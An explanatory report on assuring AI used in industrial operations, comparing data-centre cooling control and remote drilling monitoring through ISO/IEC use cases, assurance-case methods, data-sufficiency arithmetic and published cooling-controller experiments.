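# Assurance of AI in critical industrial operations: data sufficiency, failsafe modes and robustness testing

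## How AI is used in cooling control and remote drilling

Industrial plants now use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict how equipment will behave, advise its operators and sometimes control it directly. Assurance here means confidence, justified by evidence that others can inspect, that such a system is safe enough for a stated use. The system's output can directly or indirectly move a valve, fan or pump, so a mistake can overheat a hall of servers or let gas into an oil well. Data-centre cooling and remote drilling are useful to compare because sensors cover most of what matters in a data centre, whereas the most important part of a drilling operation is kilometres underground and the crew has to infer its condition from signs at the surface.

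### The layers of control in a plant

Operational technology (OT) is the computers, controllers and sensors that monitor and move physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the basic unit of OT, the control loop. A sensor measures a quantity such as air temperature. A controller compares the reading with a setpoint, the target value, and computes a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the correction, and the next reading shows the effect. Many local controllers use PID, an old and simple formula that adds terms for the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

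In supervisory control, a slower loop chooses the setpoints and faster local loops hold them. According to NIST, the cycle times of such loops range from milliseconds to minutes. Operators supervise both levels from screens where they can read the state of the process, change a setpoint or take manual control.

The safety instrumented system is separate from this stack, with its own sensors, logic and valves or switches. Its only task is to bring the process to a safe state when the process crosses a limit. Designers traditionally kept it physically separate so that a failure in the ordinary control system could not disable it, though NIST notes that some newer products let the two systems communicate or combine them in one device.

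AI can be used at almost any level of a plant's systems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cyber agency CISA, its Australian counterpart ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies, sorts the uses by the Purdue model, a common scheme that numbers those systems from field devices (level 0) to the business network (levels 4 and 5). Some local controllers run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies. At higher levels, models look for early signs of equipment trouble, predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to operators. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are mostly used at the business levels, and CISA and ASD's ACSC write that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

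What happens to the AI's output matters more than the layer the AI runs in. In monitoring, a model flags something and a person investigates. In advisory mode, the system proposes an action and a person decides whether to carry it out. In closed-loop mode, the output goes straight to the equipment, though control engineers also use "closed-loop" for any feedback controller, with or without AI. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

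Advisory mode is weaker protection than it sounds, though. If an operator accepts every suggestion, the AI is in effect controlling the plant in closed loop, with a delay. Linn Iren Vestly Bergh, a senior adviser at Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, warns that the attention of the person supervising can wander, partly because the work becomes routine and partly because the AI's version of the truth clouds their judgement.

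Closed-loop systems also differ in how directly the AI controls the equipment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers live experiments on the cooling of two commercial buildings that used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The software only picked setpoints, and the existing controllers tracked them. At Google, the software described in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) set fan speeds and water valves directly, recalculating every 30 seconds. Limiting the AI to setpoints keeps a familiar layer between it and the machinery, but doesn't protect against a bad setpoint, because a good local controller will still hold it.

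### Cooling a data centre

Nearly all the electricity that a server uses turns into heat, which must be removed. Lazic and colleagues describe the usual cooling loop. A chiller and evaporative cooling towers cool water, which flows to air handling units on the server floor. Fans in those units blow cooled air into a "cold aisle" between two rows of racks. The servers draw in this air and exhaust it into a "hot aisle", and a physical barrier usually keeps the hot and cold air from mixing. The hot air then returns to the units, where the water absorbs its heat. *DCoPilot* (2026) treats this chain as two stages, indoor air and outdoor heat rejection, which operators can control independently. In liquid cooling, the coolant runs directly to the servers.

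The rate of heat removal equals the mass flow of the fluid times its specific heat times its rise in temperature. Removing one megawatt with air that warms by 12 °C takes about 83 kilograms of air a second, or about 70 cubic metres. Water with the same temperature rise needs only about 20 litres a second. A controller can therefore remove more heat by supplying colder air or water, which takes chiller work, or by supplying more of it, which takes fan or pump power (fan power grows roughly with the cube of fan speed). The server load and the temperature of the arriving water also change for reasons that the floor's cooling controller cannot influence.

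Data centre operators have long kept their facilities colder than necessary. Some once set thermostats as low as 55 °F (13 °C), according to *Raise temperature*, a page from the US government's ENERGY STAR programme. In 2008 the engineering society ASHRAE widened its recommended range for air entering the server to roughly 18–27 °C. In a letter to a European Commission official, ASHRAE (2025) cited reports of higher temperatures, 29.4 °C at Facebook and 35 °C at Microsoft's Dublin site. It declined to encourage a blanket increase, however, and repeated its advice to collect appropriate data on each site first.

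Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* that nearly 20% of high-impact outages cost more than $1 million, and they link conservative design and management to the pressure to avoid such losses. This caution uses more energy. Cooling takes 7–30% of a data centre's demand, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026). According to ENERGY STAR's *How to Balance Ambient Data Center Setpoints with IT Equipment Energy Use*, each degree of warmer inlet air saves up to 4% of cooling costs. Above the recommended range, however, the servers' own fans speed up and offset some of the saving. The cheapest safe temperature is therefore neither the coldest nor the warmest, and it changes with the load and the weather.

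Plants can track that moving target without AI. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, uses the conventional "trim and respond" rule as its baseline. Every two to five minutes, the rule raises the coolant setpoint by 0.1 °C to save energy and lowers it by 0.3 °C for each request for more cooling, keeping it between 18 and 30 °C. Raising the setpoint across the whole range takes 120 steps, or at least four hours, whereas ten simultaneous requests lower it by 3 °C. An engineer can see from the rule that the setpoint rises slowly towards riskier temperatures and falls quickly when more cooling is needed.

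A learned controller can find savings that fixed rules miss. Lazic and colleagues found that independent local controllers may settle into a state where some air handling units do little work while others run at full capacity, and their software optimised all the units together. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes another controller, developed by the AI laboratory DeepMind for Google's data centres, that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes before it picks a configuration. Engineers cannot read a neural network's weights the way they read trim and respond, so confidence in the network has to come from tests, limits and records of operation. Those records are still sparse. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that deployment evidence has not kept pace with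 the sophistication of the algorithms.

### Drilling a well from a distance

A rig turns a drill bit at the end of a long pipe while pumps push a dense fluid, called mud, down the pipe and back up around the outside. The mud carries the broken rock to the surface, and its weight presses against the walls of the hole. When the mud is still, the pressure at the bottom equals density times gravity times depth. At 3,000 metres, mud of 1,200 kilograms per cubic metre gives about 35 megapascals, roughly 350 times atmospheric pressure. Friction adds some pressure during pumping.

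That pressure has to stay inside a band, the mud window. GEO ExPro's *Geomechanical models not a luxury but a risk management tool* sets out its limits, which fit in one expression:

highest of (pore pressure, collapse pressure) < mud pressure < fracture pressure

Pore pressure is the pressure of the gas, oil or water in the rock. If the mud pressure falls below it, that fluid can push into the well, which is called a kick. If the mud pressure falls below the collapse pressure, the wall of the hole becomes unstable. D. Nicolas Espinoza's textbook chapter *The mud window* explains that too much pressure can drive an uncontrolled fracture through the rock, and the mud drains into it. Losing enough mud reduces the weight of the column, so excess pressure can also lead to a kick. When a kick occurs, the crew closes the blowout preventer, a stack of heavy valves at the top of the well, and works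 the fluid out under control. If the crew loses control of the kick, it becomes a blowout.

Crews cannot directly measure the pore pressure of rock that the bit has not yet reached, so engineers estimate it from geological models, and the crew recognises a kick by its symptoms. PETEX's *Special Drilling Operations*, a University of Texas training book, covers the main ones: extra volume in the mud tanks (pit gain), more mud flowing out of the well, a sudden change in drilling speed, a drop in circulating pressure, and shows of gas, oil or salt water. Most of these can also have harmless causes, and inaccurate sensors make a kick harder to recognise. In JPT's *Trends in Remote Operations and Drilling Systems Automation* in early 2023, the drilling consultant John de Wardt put the measured errors of traditional rig sensors at around ±20% for key data such as pit volume, the first symptom in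 PETEX's chapter on detecting kicks.

Much of the monitoring of drilling now happens off site. In a real-time operating centre, specialists follow data from many rigs at once and advise the rig crews. De Wardt reported that at one major service company more than 80% of jobs had a remote component. Staff in these centres have only the information that the sensors and the data link deliver. According to Havtil, workers offshore have also largely moved from using their eyes, ears and noses to evaluating predictions on a screen, usually from a machine-learning system.

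So far the industry uses AI mostly in advisory roles, despite trials such as the "fully automated" land rig that de Wardt mentions. Havtil's *AI on the fast track*, which summarises a 2024 review by the assurance company DNV, expects AI to reach control functions such as well control only in the longer term. It expects autonomous systems to come first where they can do little damage, as in subsea vehicles and drones. The review also raises a problem for every advisory system, because an algorithm may raise no alarm in a situation outside its training, and someone then has to notice from other information that something is wrong. Havtil concludes that plants need ways to detect unsafe conditions independently of the system containing the AI.

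### From a good score to an assurance case

Developers usually report a model's average performance, which is little help in judging the risk to a plant because the average is the same whether errors are scattered or consecutive. A cooling controller that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so if 99.9% of them are good, about 105 are bad. Those 105 might do no harm if they were scattered over a mild year, but in a row they would last almost nine hours. Bad decisions are more likely to come in a row than chance would suggest, because a model tends to fail in conditions that its training data hardly covered, such as a heatwave during a chiller fault.

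False alarms can also outnumber true ones when kicks are rare. Suppose a centre monitors thirty rigs and each has a kick every hundred days. A detector that catches every kick but raises a false alarm in 1% of the hours without one will raise about seven false alarms a day and one true alarm about every three days. That is 24 false alarms for each true one, even though the detector is right 99% of the time. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones, and warn that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further human error.

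Operators' trust in a system does not establish that it is dependable either. Zhang and colleagues cite industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI-based decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024, and trust can change this much without any change in the systems. An assurance case (called a safety case when the claim concerns safety) is a firmer basis for confidence. It consists of a claim about a system in a stated context, evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Regulators in nuclear energy and air-traffic control already require such cases.

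AMLAS, from the University of York, is probably the most developed published method for assuring machine learning. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a car that must recognise stop signs. The engineers start from the hazard, a missed sign, and use the braking distance and the number of video frames needed to confirm a detection to set the first requirement, that the detector must find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. A second requirement caps false detections at 1% per frame, because needless braking also causes collisions, and a third limits the error in the sign's position. The engineers then translate these requirements into a score that the model must achieve across set ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign.

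The remaining stages of AMLAS cover data, training, verification and deployment. Verification uses data that its collectors keep independent of the model's development, with a deliberate surplus of hard cases. A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. The method produces a chain of reasoning in which a sceptic can challenge each step, for example by asking why the figure is 80 metres or why a given amount of fog is enough. Paterson and colleagues leave open how to define precise safety metrics and how to justify the data from a safety point of view.

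AMLAS mainly addresses supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers. That suits a kick detector better than a cooling controller, whose actions change the conditions it must respond to next. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt the method to learned controllers by judging whole sequences of actions. One of their requirements limits a vehicle to 20 steps in unsafe zones, and a limit on minutes above a maximum server temperature would have the same form. However, they demonstrate the method on a small wheeled vehicle in simulation, which is very different from a working plant.

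An assurance case for AI in a plant depends on four things. The data must be sufficient to support the claim across the whole operating envelope, which is the range of conditions and actions that engineers designed the system for and operators allow. The inputs need a standard format with agreed meanings, so that a model never mistakes return air for supply air or one unit of pressure for another. The plant needs a failsafe mode, a prearranged behaviour that brings the process to a safe state when the AI or its inputs fail. The system also needs robustness tests against common benchmarks (shared datasets or simulators with fixed tasks and scores) to show how well its performance and safety hold up when conditions differ from those its designers expected.

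## The assurance needs that industrial deployments report

Suppliers of industrial AI have described what they need in ISO/IEC TR 24030, a technical report that collects examples and is published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. According to the 2021 edition, experts submitted the first 132 examples between July 2018 and November 2019. GSO (2024), the standards organisation of the Gulf states, adopted that edition without technical changes. The full submissions are in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Use cases* (2019), a December working draft that the editors circulated for comment and that is not a standard.

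Every contributor received the same form, with fields for what the system does, how to measure its success, what threatens it, "challenges and issues", and "standardization opportunities/requirements". The last two fields record the needs that suppliers chose to mention, which is weaker evidence than an audit or an accident record, but the answers come from people close to the systems.

### A thermal model for a data centre

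Use case 35 is a prototype from the engineering company ABB. When a hot spot forms near a cabinet in a server hall, the operator has to decide which air control units to adjust. Correlation is unreliable for this decision because many units and cabinets warm up together on a hot afternoon, including units whose air never reaches the affected cabinet. ABB therefore looked for a causal link between each unit and each cabinet.

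The engineers modelled the layout of the hall in a simulation program, 6SigmaRoom. They recorded the temperature and flow of the air from each unit and the temperature at each cabinet's inlet, then tested the recordings for Granger causality. A variable X "Granger-causes" a variable Y if past values of X improve the prediction of Y beyond what past values of Y can do alone. ABB's entry defines this in words. The usual linear test compares two regressions:

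(1) Yₜ = a₀ + a₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + aₚYₜ₋ₚ + error

(2) Yₜ = c₀ + c₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + cₚYₜ₋ₚ + b₁Xₜ₋₁ + … + bₚXₜ₋ₚ + error

Here Y is the cabinet's inlet temperature, X is the flow from one unit, and p is the number of past readings that each regression uses. If the unit has no bearing on the cabinet, all the b coefficients are zero and the second regression predicts hardly better than the first. The test statistic measures the improvement:

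F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / p] ÷ [RSS₂ / (T − 2p − 1)]

RSS is the sum of the squared errors of each regression, and T is the number of time points. Suppose p is 3, T is 500, and including the unit's history reduces RSS from 120 to 100. F is then about 33, whereas by chance alone it would exceed 2.6 only about one time in twenty.

A high F-statistic shows that one series helps to forecast another, but not that one drives the other. If a rise in server load first speeds up a unit's fan and later warms a distant cabinet, the fan's history will help to predict the cabinet's temperature even though the fan's air doesn't reach it. Testing many pairs also produces false links. A hall with 20 units and 200 cabinets has 4,000 pairs, and about 200 of them would pass the one-in-twenty threshold by chance even if no unit affected any cabinet. In a simulator, engineers can avoid mistaking prediction for causation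 by changing one unit at a time, but operators have less freedom to experiment with live servers.

ABB reports that the units the test picked out also had a larger share of influence on the cabinet, according to an index that the simulation calculates. The temperatures came from the simulation too, so the agreement shows that the test can recover simulated airflow. It does not show whether the simulated airflow matches that in a real hall. The entry includes no figure for temperature error or energy saved.

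ABB lists four topics for standardisation: robustness testing, benchmark datasets, a failsafe mode of operation, and an input data format with an "application side information model" (a formal description of what each signal means). The only challenge it names is data sufficiency. The entry doesn't explain any of these, but the method suggests why each would matter.

ABB's regression cannot estimate a cooling unit's effect if the unit has always run at the same flow, however many months of readings the plant has stored. If someone has swapped the labels of two units, the test will return the same high F value but credit the wrong unit, so the error cannot be detected from the statistics. Moving a row of racks changes the airflow and can make last year's links between units and cabinets wrong. An operator who trusts those links might turn down the unit that was keeping a cabinet cool, and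 the hall would then need a safe setting to return to. Without a shared dataset, nobody can tell whether ABB's method finds the right units more often than a competing method.

### A command centre for drilling rigs

Use case 36 was already in operation in 2019. Flutura, an industrial analytics company, had connected its product Cerebra to 150 oil rigs, and the software processed more than 170 signals a second from each rig's surface and downhole sensors. The entry gives the data volume once as 2.5 billion points "each", apparently meaning each rig, and once as 2.5 billion points each day. The daily figure fits a total for all the rigs, since 170 signals a second from 150 rigs come to about 2.2 billion points a day.

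Cerebra was deployed to save time. It generated daily performance reports and showed engineers when a rig was idle, off or down, and why. Flutura also says that the live view gave early warnings so that crews could act immediately. Its two performance indicators, lost time and total drilling time, would reveal a missed warning only if it led to a delay.

Flutura lists eight needs. It wants equipment makers to fit a minimum set of sensors for each type of machine (for a pump, these would measure flow in and out, vibration, rotation speed, and the temperature and pressure of the lubricating oil) and equipment owners to make the key readings available. It wants standard data formats, because every organisation stores data differently and Flutura has to customise its product each time. It also asks for guidelines on sampling rates, on how to derive a model's inputs from raw signals, on codes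 for events, on codes for faults, and on maintenance records. Flutura wants vibration readings at least every millisecond because slower sampling can miss vibration. For example, readings taken once a second cannot reveal the vibration of a pipe that turns twice a second.

Most of these items would create work for equipment makers and plant owners and save work for Flutura. That doesn't make them wrong, but it may help explain why the list includes many data requests and no robustness tests or failsafe mode. Another possible reason is that Cerebra only monitors the rigs, so a software failure wouldn't move any equipment. If that is the reason, we would expect requests for failsafe modes to come from deployments where the system controls equipment rather than only informing people.

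### Which needs recur

Eight more entries in the draft help to test this. The table below marks a need "yes" if the entry names it as a matter for standardisation, a challenge or a threat, and "related" if the entry raises a similar issue. For example, Flutura's requests for key sensors are related to data sufficiency, but they don't specify how much history a model needs or which conditions it should cover.

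| Use case | What the AI does | Data sufficiency | Input format | Failsafe mode | Robustness tests | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34: robotic insertion | controls a robot | related | no | yes | related | yes |
| 35: data-centre cooling | advises an operator | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 36: remote drilling | monitors rigs | related | yes | no | no | related |
| 37: adhesive quality | predicts quality failures | related | yes | related | related | related |
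| 38: circuit breakers | analyses past failures | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| 39: batch processing | finds bad batches | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| 40: flow-meter calibration | sets valves and drives | related | yes | related | related | related |
| 51: power transformers | grades their condition | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| 109: energy networks | recommends settings | related | yes | no | related | no |
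| 132: home air conditioner | sets the temperature | no | no | no | no | no |
| **Total "yes"** | | **4** | **8** | **2** | **1** | **2** |

Standard input formats are the most frequently reported need by a clear margin, but the ten entries are not independent. Use cases 36, 37 and 40 all come from Flutura and repeat the same eight items almost word for word. Use cases 35, 38, 39 and 51 draw on ABB's papers, and the robot entry also cites ABB. Counting each company once leaves about four sources, three of which report a need for standard formats. Every "yes" for data sufficiency comes from ABB, as does the only "yes" for robustness tests.

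The developers' actions are better evidence of a data shortage than what they listed. For use case 39, ABB had records of four batches of pasteurised milk. Its engineers generated 50 synthetic batches from them, put anomalies into some, and showed that their model could separate the bad batches from the good. The 50 batches contain only the variety of the original four plus whatever variation the engineers added, so the faults the model found were of a kind the engineers had already imagined.

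Use case 38 had far more records, with 49 variables for about 56,000 circuit breakers, but at the normal failure rate of 0.2% there would be only about 112 failures to learn from. The manufacturer also had no data on how customers operated the breakers, although misuse can cause failure. ABB still found five rules that picked out groups with a failure rate of up to 7%. ABB concluded that the rules reflected weak spots in manufacturing, but they might instead reflect customers who bought certain models and ran them harder.

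The requests for standard formats also differ in what they would standardize. ABB wants records from manufacturing and later use to share one representation. The developers of use case 109, who trained software on simulated gas networks, want simulator makers to offer common interfaces, because each simulator has its own data format. All of them want to avoid rebuilding the same connection for every plant.

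The table gives only weak support to the explanation that only controlling systems need a failsafe mode. Only the robot, the flow-meter software and the air conditioner pass their output straight to equipment. Two of these three entries mention a failsafe mode or something related, as do two of the other seven. If the four mentions were distributed at random among the ten entries, the controlling systems would get at least two of them about a third of the time.

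Individual entries are more direct evidence against the explanation. ABB's cooling model only advises an operator, yet ABB asks for a failsafe mode. Flutura's adhesive software predicts quality failures and leaves the response to staff, yet Flutura asks for guidelines on recovering from disasters, because "any kind of inaccurate prediction can lead to a disaster". The same sentence appears in the entry for the flow-meter system, which sends its settings to the valves and leaves small final adjustments to a person. Flutura's lists for these two systems include four items that its drilling list lacks, on training, explainability, evaluation and recovery. The drilling list may simply be a shorter version of a stock list.

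A blank field can also omit a need that the designers have already met. The air conditioner in use case 132 learns its owner's preferred temperatures in the cloud and adjusts the model on the device, as often as once an hour. If the network fails, the device keeps using its current model. Its makers therefore planned for one kind of failure, but they list only a standard for making several AI systems work together.

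The standards committee's analysis of use case 51 is the best evidence that suppliers' lists are incomplete. ABB had trained twelve algorithms on data from 1,000 power transformers that human experts had graded green, yellow or red. Its only request in the entry was for a standard format and analysis of data on equipment performance. ISO/IEC's draft compares three ways to decide when a transformer needs maintenance: the manufacturer's schedule, an expert's judgement, and a neural network with extra readings such as temperature, vibration and noise. The committee concluded that the network could improve the schedule but might also lead to safety and operational problems that end in a grid failure.

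The committee used this comparison to identify 17 issues for standards to address, including the minimum amount of training data, the treatment of missing readings, common fault codes, criteria for validation and retraining, and a failsafe mode. The system only grades transformers and does not control them, but its advice can still do damage if it leads staff to postpone a repair. Software at a drilling centre can likewise do damage if it misses a warning, so the absence of a failsafe mode from Flutura's list is not evidence that remote drilling can do without one.

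### What the later editions kept

The contents list that GSO reproduces shows that the 2021 edition kept all ten use cases and moved the transformer analysis to an annex. The second edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), selected 51 of the original examples that were in operation and added 30 new ones. Of the ten in the table, it kept only the three Flutura cases and the air conditioner case, and it dropped the transformer annex.

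None of the 2019 entries for the four survivors explicitly mentions data sufficiency, a failsafe mode, robustness tests or benchmarks. Taken alone, these entries could suggest that working systems mainly need tidier data. Developers may solve the other problems on the way from prototype to operation, but companies with a product to sell may also be less willing than researchers to list its gaps. The entries cannot settle this, because three of the four survivors come from one vendor, and a difference between vendors would look the same as a difference between prototypes and working systems.

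The collection has broader limits too. Contributors volunteered their examples, and the guidance accepted company white papers as sources. ISO does not endorse the descriptions. In the ISO/IEC draft, the committee complained that few entries identified the people affected and that manufacturing and mobility were over-represented. The ten entries in the table are a selection that leaves out other industrial examples, such as jet-engine maintenance. The count can show that a need arose in more than one place, but not what share of industrial AI has that need or which need is most dangerous to neglect. The entries date from 2018 and 2019, before most of today's models existed.

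### Readiness criteria for industrial robots

A newer and more systematic list comes from *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026), which assesses robotics models that learn from broad data and can adapt to many tasks or robots. The researchers, from Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, drew the list from 125 works on industrial robotics rather than by asking suppliers what they wanted. They grouped the recurring demands under eleven headings, including safety and compliance, robustness and reliability, integration and cost, benchmarking, and data. They then considered each heading from 47 angles, such as hardware, noise and fault recovery, and condensed the resulting 517 combinations into 149 yes-or-no criteria.

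Scoring 324 models against 149 criteria takes 48,276 decisions, too many for experts to make by hand, so Kube and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.1. They gave it one paper and one criterion at a time, so that earlier judgements could not influence later ones, and told it to answer "no" unless the paper clearly supported a "yes". The run took more than five days.

The researchers checked the method against expert ratings of three papers, and it matched the experts on 96.6% of 447 decisions. This figure makes the method look better than it is, because the experts answered "no" so often that a program that always answered "no" would have scored 93%. The reported error rates imply that GPT-5.1 found 24 of the 31 criteria that the experts considered met and wrongly accepted eight others, so about one in four of its "yes" answers was wrong. Kube and colleagues call their scores a cautious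 lower bound, but in this check the method accepted slightly more criteria than the experts did, 32 compared with 31.

Even with that margin of error, the scores are low. The best model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 12% of the criteria, and the next four met about 11%. The shortfall was also uneven:

| Heading | Models that met at least one criterion | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability and flexibility | 75.6% | 8.9% |
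| Benchmarking and evaluation | 75.3% | 9.9% |
| Data requirements and use | 70.7% | 9.7% |
| Robustness and reliability | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Cost and integration | 7.1% | 0.8% |
| Real-time performance | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Safety and compliance | 3.4% | 0.3% |

The safety figure corresponds to 11 of the 324 models. GPT-5.1 found material relevant to real-time safety reactions in 81% of the papers, so researchers had not simply overlooked the subject. However, it judged that only one model met the criterion. Material on robustness to the environment appeared in 99% of the papers, but about 4% of the models met that criterion.

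A score of 12% does not mean that a robot is 12% ready for factory use, because the criteria all have equal weight and some requirements deliberately appear under several headings. A missing document lowers the score as much as a missing safety check. The method scores what a paper documents, and a research paper may leave out completed engineering work. The models handle objects, so a cooling plant or an oil well would need its own criteria.

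The survey and the ISO/IEC entries differ most on benchmarks. Only two of the ten entries include a request for benchmarks, whereas three quarters of the robotics models met at least one benchmarking criterion, probably because researchers need benchmark results to publish and vendors don't need them to sell. Integration, by contrast, is close to what suppliers request most, since incompatible data formats cost them money at every new site, but it is among the areas where the research models did worst. Safety gets little attention in either source, perhaps partly because of suppliers' commercial interests and researchers' publishing habits.

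## How much data is enough

ABB left data sufficiency undefined. A workable definition is that data are sufficient if they support what someone claims for a model across its operating envelope, so nobody can judge whether a plant has enough data until that claim is stated. For example, a year of records from one server hall may be enough to show that a model predicts the next day's aisle temperatures to within half a degree in ordinary weather, but may be useless for showing that the model will pick safe setpoints while a chiller is down.

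Volume, quality and representativeness are separate matters. Volume is the number of readings, and quality is whether each one is right. Data are representative if they contain conditions in the same proportions as the plant will meet in use, but they can still be insufficient. If chiller faults take up one hour in ten thousand, a representative year contains less than one hour of them. AMLAS addresses this with a surplus of hard cases.

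More readings also cannot make up for a missing sensor. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* that better modelling cannot fully recover what the sensors never captured. Many models may then fit the same records equally well but behave differently in use. For example, a log of tank volumes alone, however long, cannot distinguish a kick from a transfer of mud between tanks, but adding a day of readings from a flow meter on the mud leaving the well might be enough to do so.

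### Why successive readings add little

A temperature sensor that reports every second produces 86,400 readings a day, but the air in a server hall takes minutes to warm or cool, so each reading nearly repeats the one before. The autocorrelation r, the correlation between one reading and the next, measures this overlap. For estimating an average, n overlapping readings are worth only about this many independent ones:

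effective sample size ≈ n(1 − r) / (1 + r)

The formula assumes that the correlation decays geometrically, so that readings k steps apart have correlation rᵏ. Compared with independent readings, this multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …), which equals (1 + r)/(1 − r). With r = 0.999 the factor is 1,999, and the day's 86,400 readings carry about as much information as 43 independent ones, or one every 33 minutes.

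Sampling less often loses almost no information in this case. At one reading every five minutes, the correlation between consecutive readings falls to 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 0.74, and the day's 288 readings are again equivalent to about 43 independent ones.

The formula also assumes that the process keeps the same average and spread, but conditions in real plants vary with the time of day, the day of the week and the season. A year of data covers only one summer, however often readings are taken. The formula concerns averages, but fast readings do matter for studying fast changes, as with Flutura's vibration signals, or when a model has to learn how the air responds in the first minute after a valve moves.

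Overlap between readings can also inflate a test score. If engineers randomly split individual readings between a training set and a test set, nearly every test reading has a near-copy in the training set, and the model can score well by memorizing it. Holding back whole weeks, or a whole site, for testing gives a lower and more believable score.

### What the log of a steady plant leaves out

As with ABB's cooling units, a log contains no evidence about settings that operators never tried. Even small departures from routine help less than one might expect. Suppose the temperature responds in a straight line to the opening of a valve. The standard error of the estimated effect is then about

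σ / (s√n)

where σ is the size of the random disturbances, s is the spread of valve positions in the data and n is the number of independent readings. A valve whose position varies by one percentage point needs a hundred times as many readings as a valve that varies by ten. If the valve never moves, no number of readings will do.

Feedback makes the logged data even harder to interpret. An ordinary controller opens the chilled-water valve because the air is warm, so the log shows open valves alongside warm air, and a careless analyst could conclude that chilled water heats the room.

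Lazic and colleagues had this problem with logs from Google's cooling units. The existing local controllers held the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset above the temperature of the entering water, so a model trained on the logs could predict the air temperature well by learning the offset, without learning what the valve does. The team therefore collected new data by changing each fan speed and valve opening by a small random step every 30 seconds. They capped the step size and kept the settings within a range based on past operation.

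The team also reduced what the model had to learn. The model was linear and used the last five readings, which covered two and a half minutes. The engineers assumed that each sensor responds only to nearby cooling units, and they shared parameters between places with the same layout. To compare sources of data, they trained three versions of the model and let each control the server floor for about a day.

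| Training data | Average cost of control | Share of data close to target |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours of random exploration | 110.2 | 85.8% |
| 1 week of logs from the local controllers | 117.9 | 77.2% |
| 3 hours of a controller following its current best estimate | 140.4 | 87.9% |

Cost is measured in the arbitrary units of the controller's objective and covers fan power and water. The averages include only the times and places where temperature and pressure were close to target. The logs held 56 times as much data as the exploration, but the controller trained on them had a 7% higher cost. The third version was trained on a wider range of settings than the logs covered, but it had the highest cost in every combination of water temperature and server load that the team compared. A wide range of settings was evidently not enough on its own, probably because none of the changes to them were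 deliberate experiments.

This evidence is weaker than "three hours beat a week" suggests. Each version ran for only about a day, and the first two costs were almost equal (115.9 and 116.6) before the team restricted the data to conditions close to target. The clearer difference is that the version trained on logs held its targets less often.

The new system cut the cost of cooling the server floor by about 6% compared with the local controllers when it used the same kind of temperature target, and by about 9% when it controlled the cold aisle directly. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) credits the project with a 17.9% cost reduction, but that figure is the drop in the controller's mathematical objective, which Lazic and colleagues distinguish from dollars. The local controllers were cheaper when the water was cool and the load was low.

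Most of the data came from operation with entering water at roughly 20–21 °C and server loads of about 65–85% of the maximum. Three hours of exploration were enough to regulate the floor in that range, but they provide little evidence about operation with a failed chiller. Lazic and colleagues leave rare conditions and gradual drift to later rounds of exploration.

Random steps are acceptable only within a range known to be safe. In *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017) start from a single action known to be safe and enlarge the permitted region as the model's possible error shrinks. Their guarantee holds for linear systems with well-behaved noise, and they tested it on a simplified model of data-centre cooling. Drilling offers much less room for this kind of exploration, because a crew that tests the upper edge of the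 mud window may fracture the rock, whereas a cold aisle that gets slightly too warm can be cooled again.

### Learning from three hundred samples a day

The most detailed public account of collecting such data comes from the two commercial buildings mentioned earlier. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the equipment supplier Trane put a learning controller called BCOOLER in charge of two chiller plants. They had no accurate simulator and less than a year of logs from Trane's rule-based controller. Each day of operation added only about 300 samples, yet the facility manager expected BCOOLER to match the old controller within weeks.

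Every five minutes, BCOOLER generates up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, all within 59 fixed limits on its actions. A group of neural networks then predicts energy use and 24 measured conditions, such as temperatures and flows, for each combination. The software discards any combination predicted to break a limit on those conditions, with an extra margin where the networks' predictions differ. From the rest, it usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty where predictions differ. Occasionally it tries a less certain combination to learn from the result.

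The logs caused the same problem as at Google. The rule-based controller had kept many settings constant, so an early model could predict energy use accurately from the weather and the load alone. When the engineers changed a setting in the model's input, its prediction hardly changed. The usual error score did not reveal this problem because it was also calculated from data in which the settings hardly varied.

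Luo and colleagues responded with tests of cause and effect. They took a moment from the data, changed one setting, and compared the change in the model's prediction with what specialists and careful analysis of past records led them to expect. For example, running two chillers at low load should use more energy than running one. They tested a few dozen such relationships, and the average error across them became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. To reduce this average error, they cut the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and sometimes accepted a higher prediction error.

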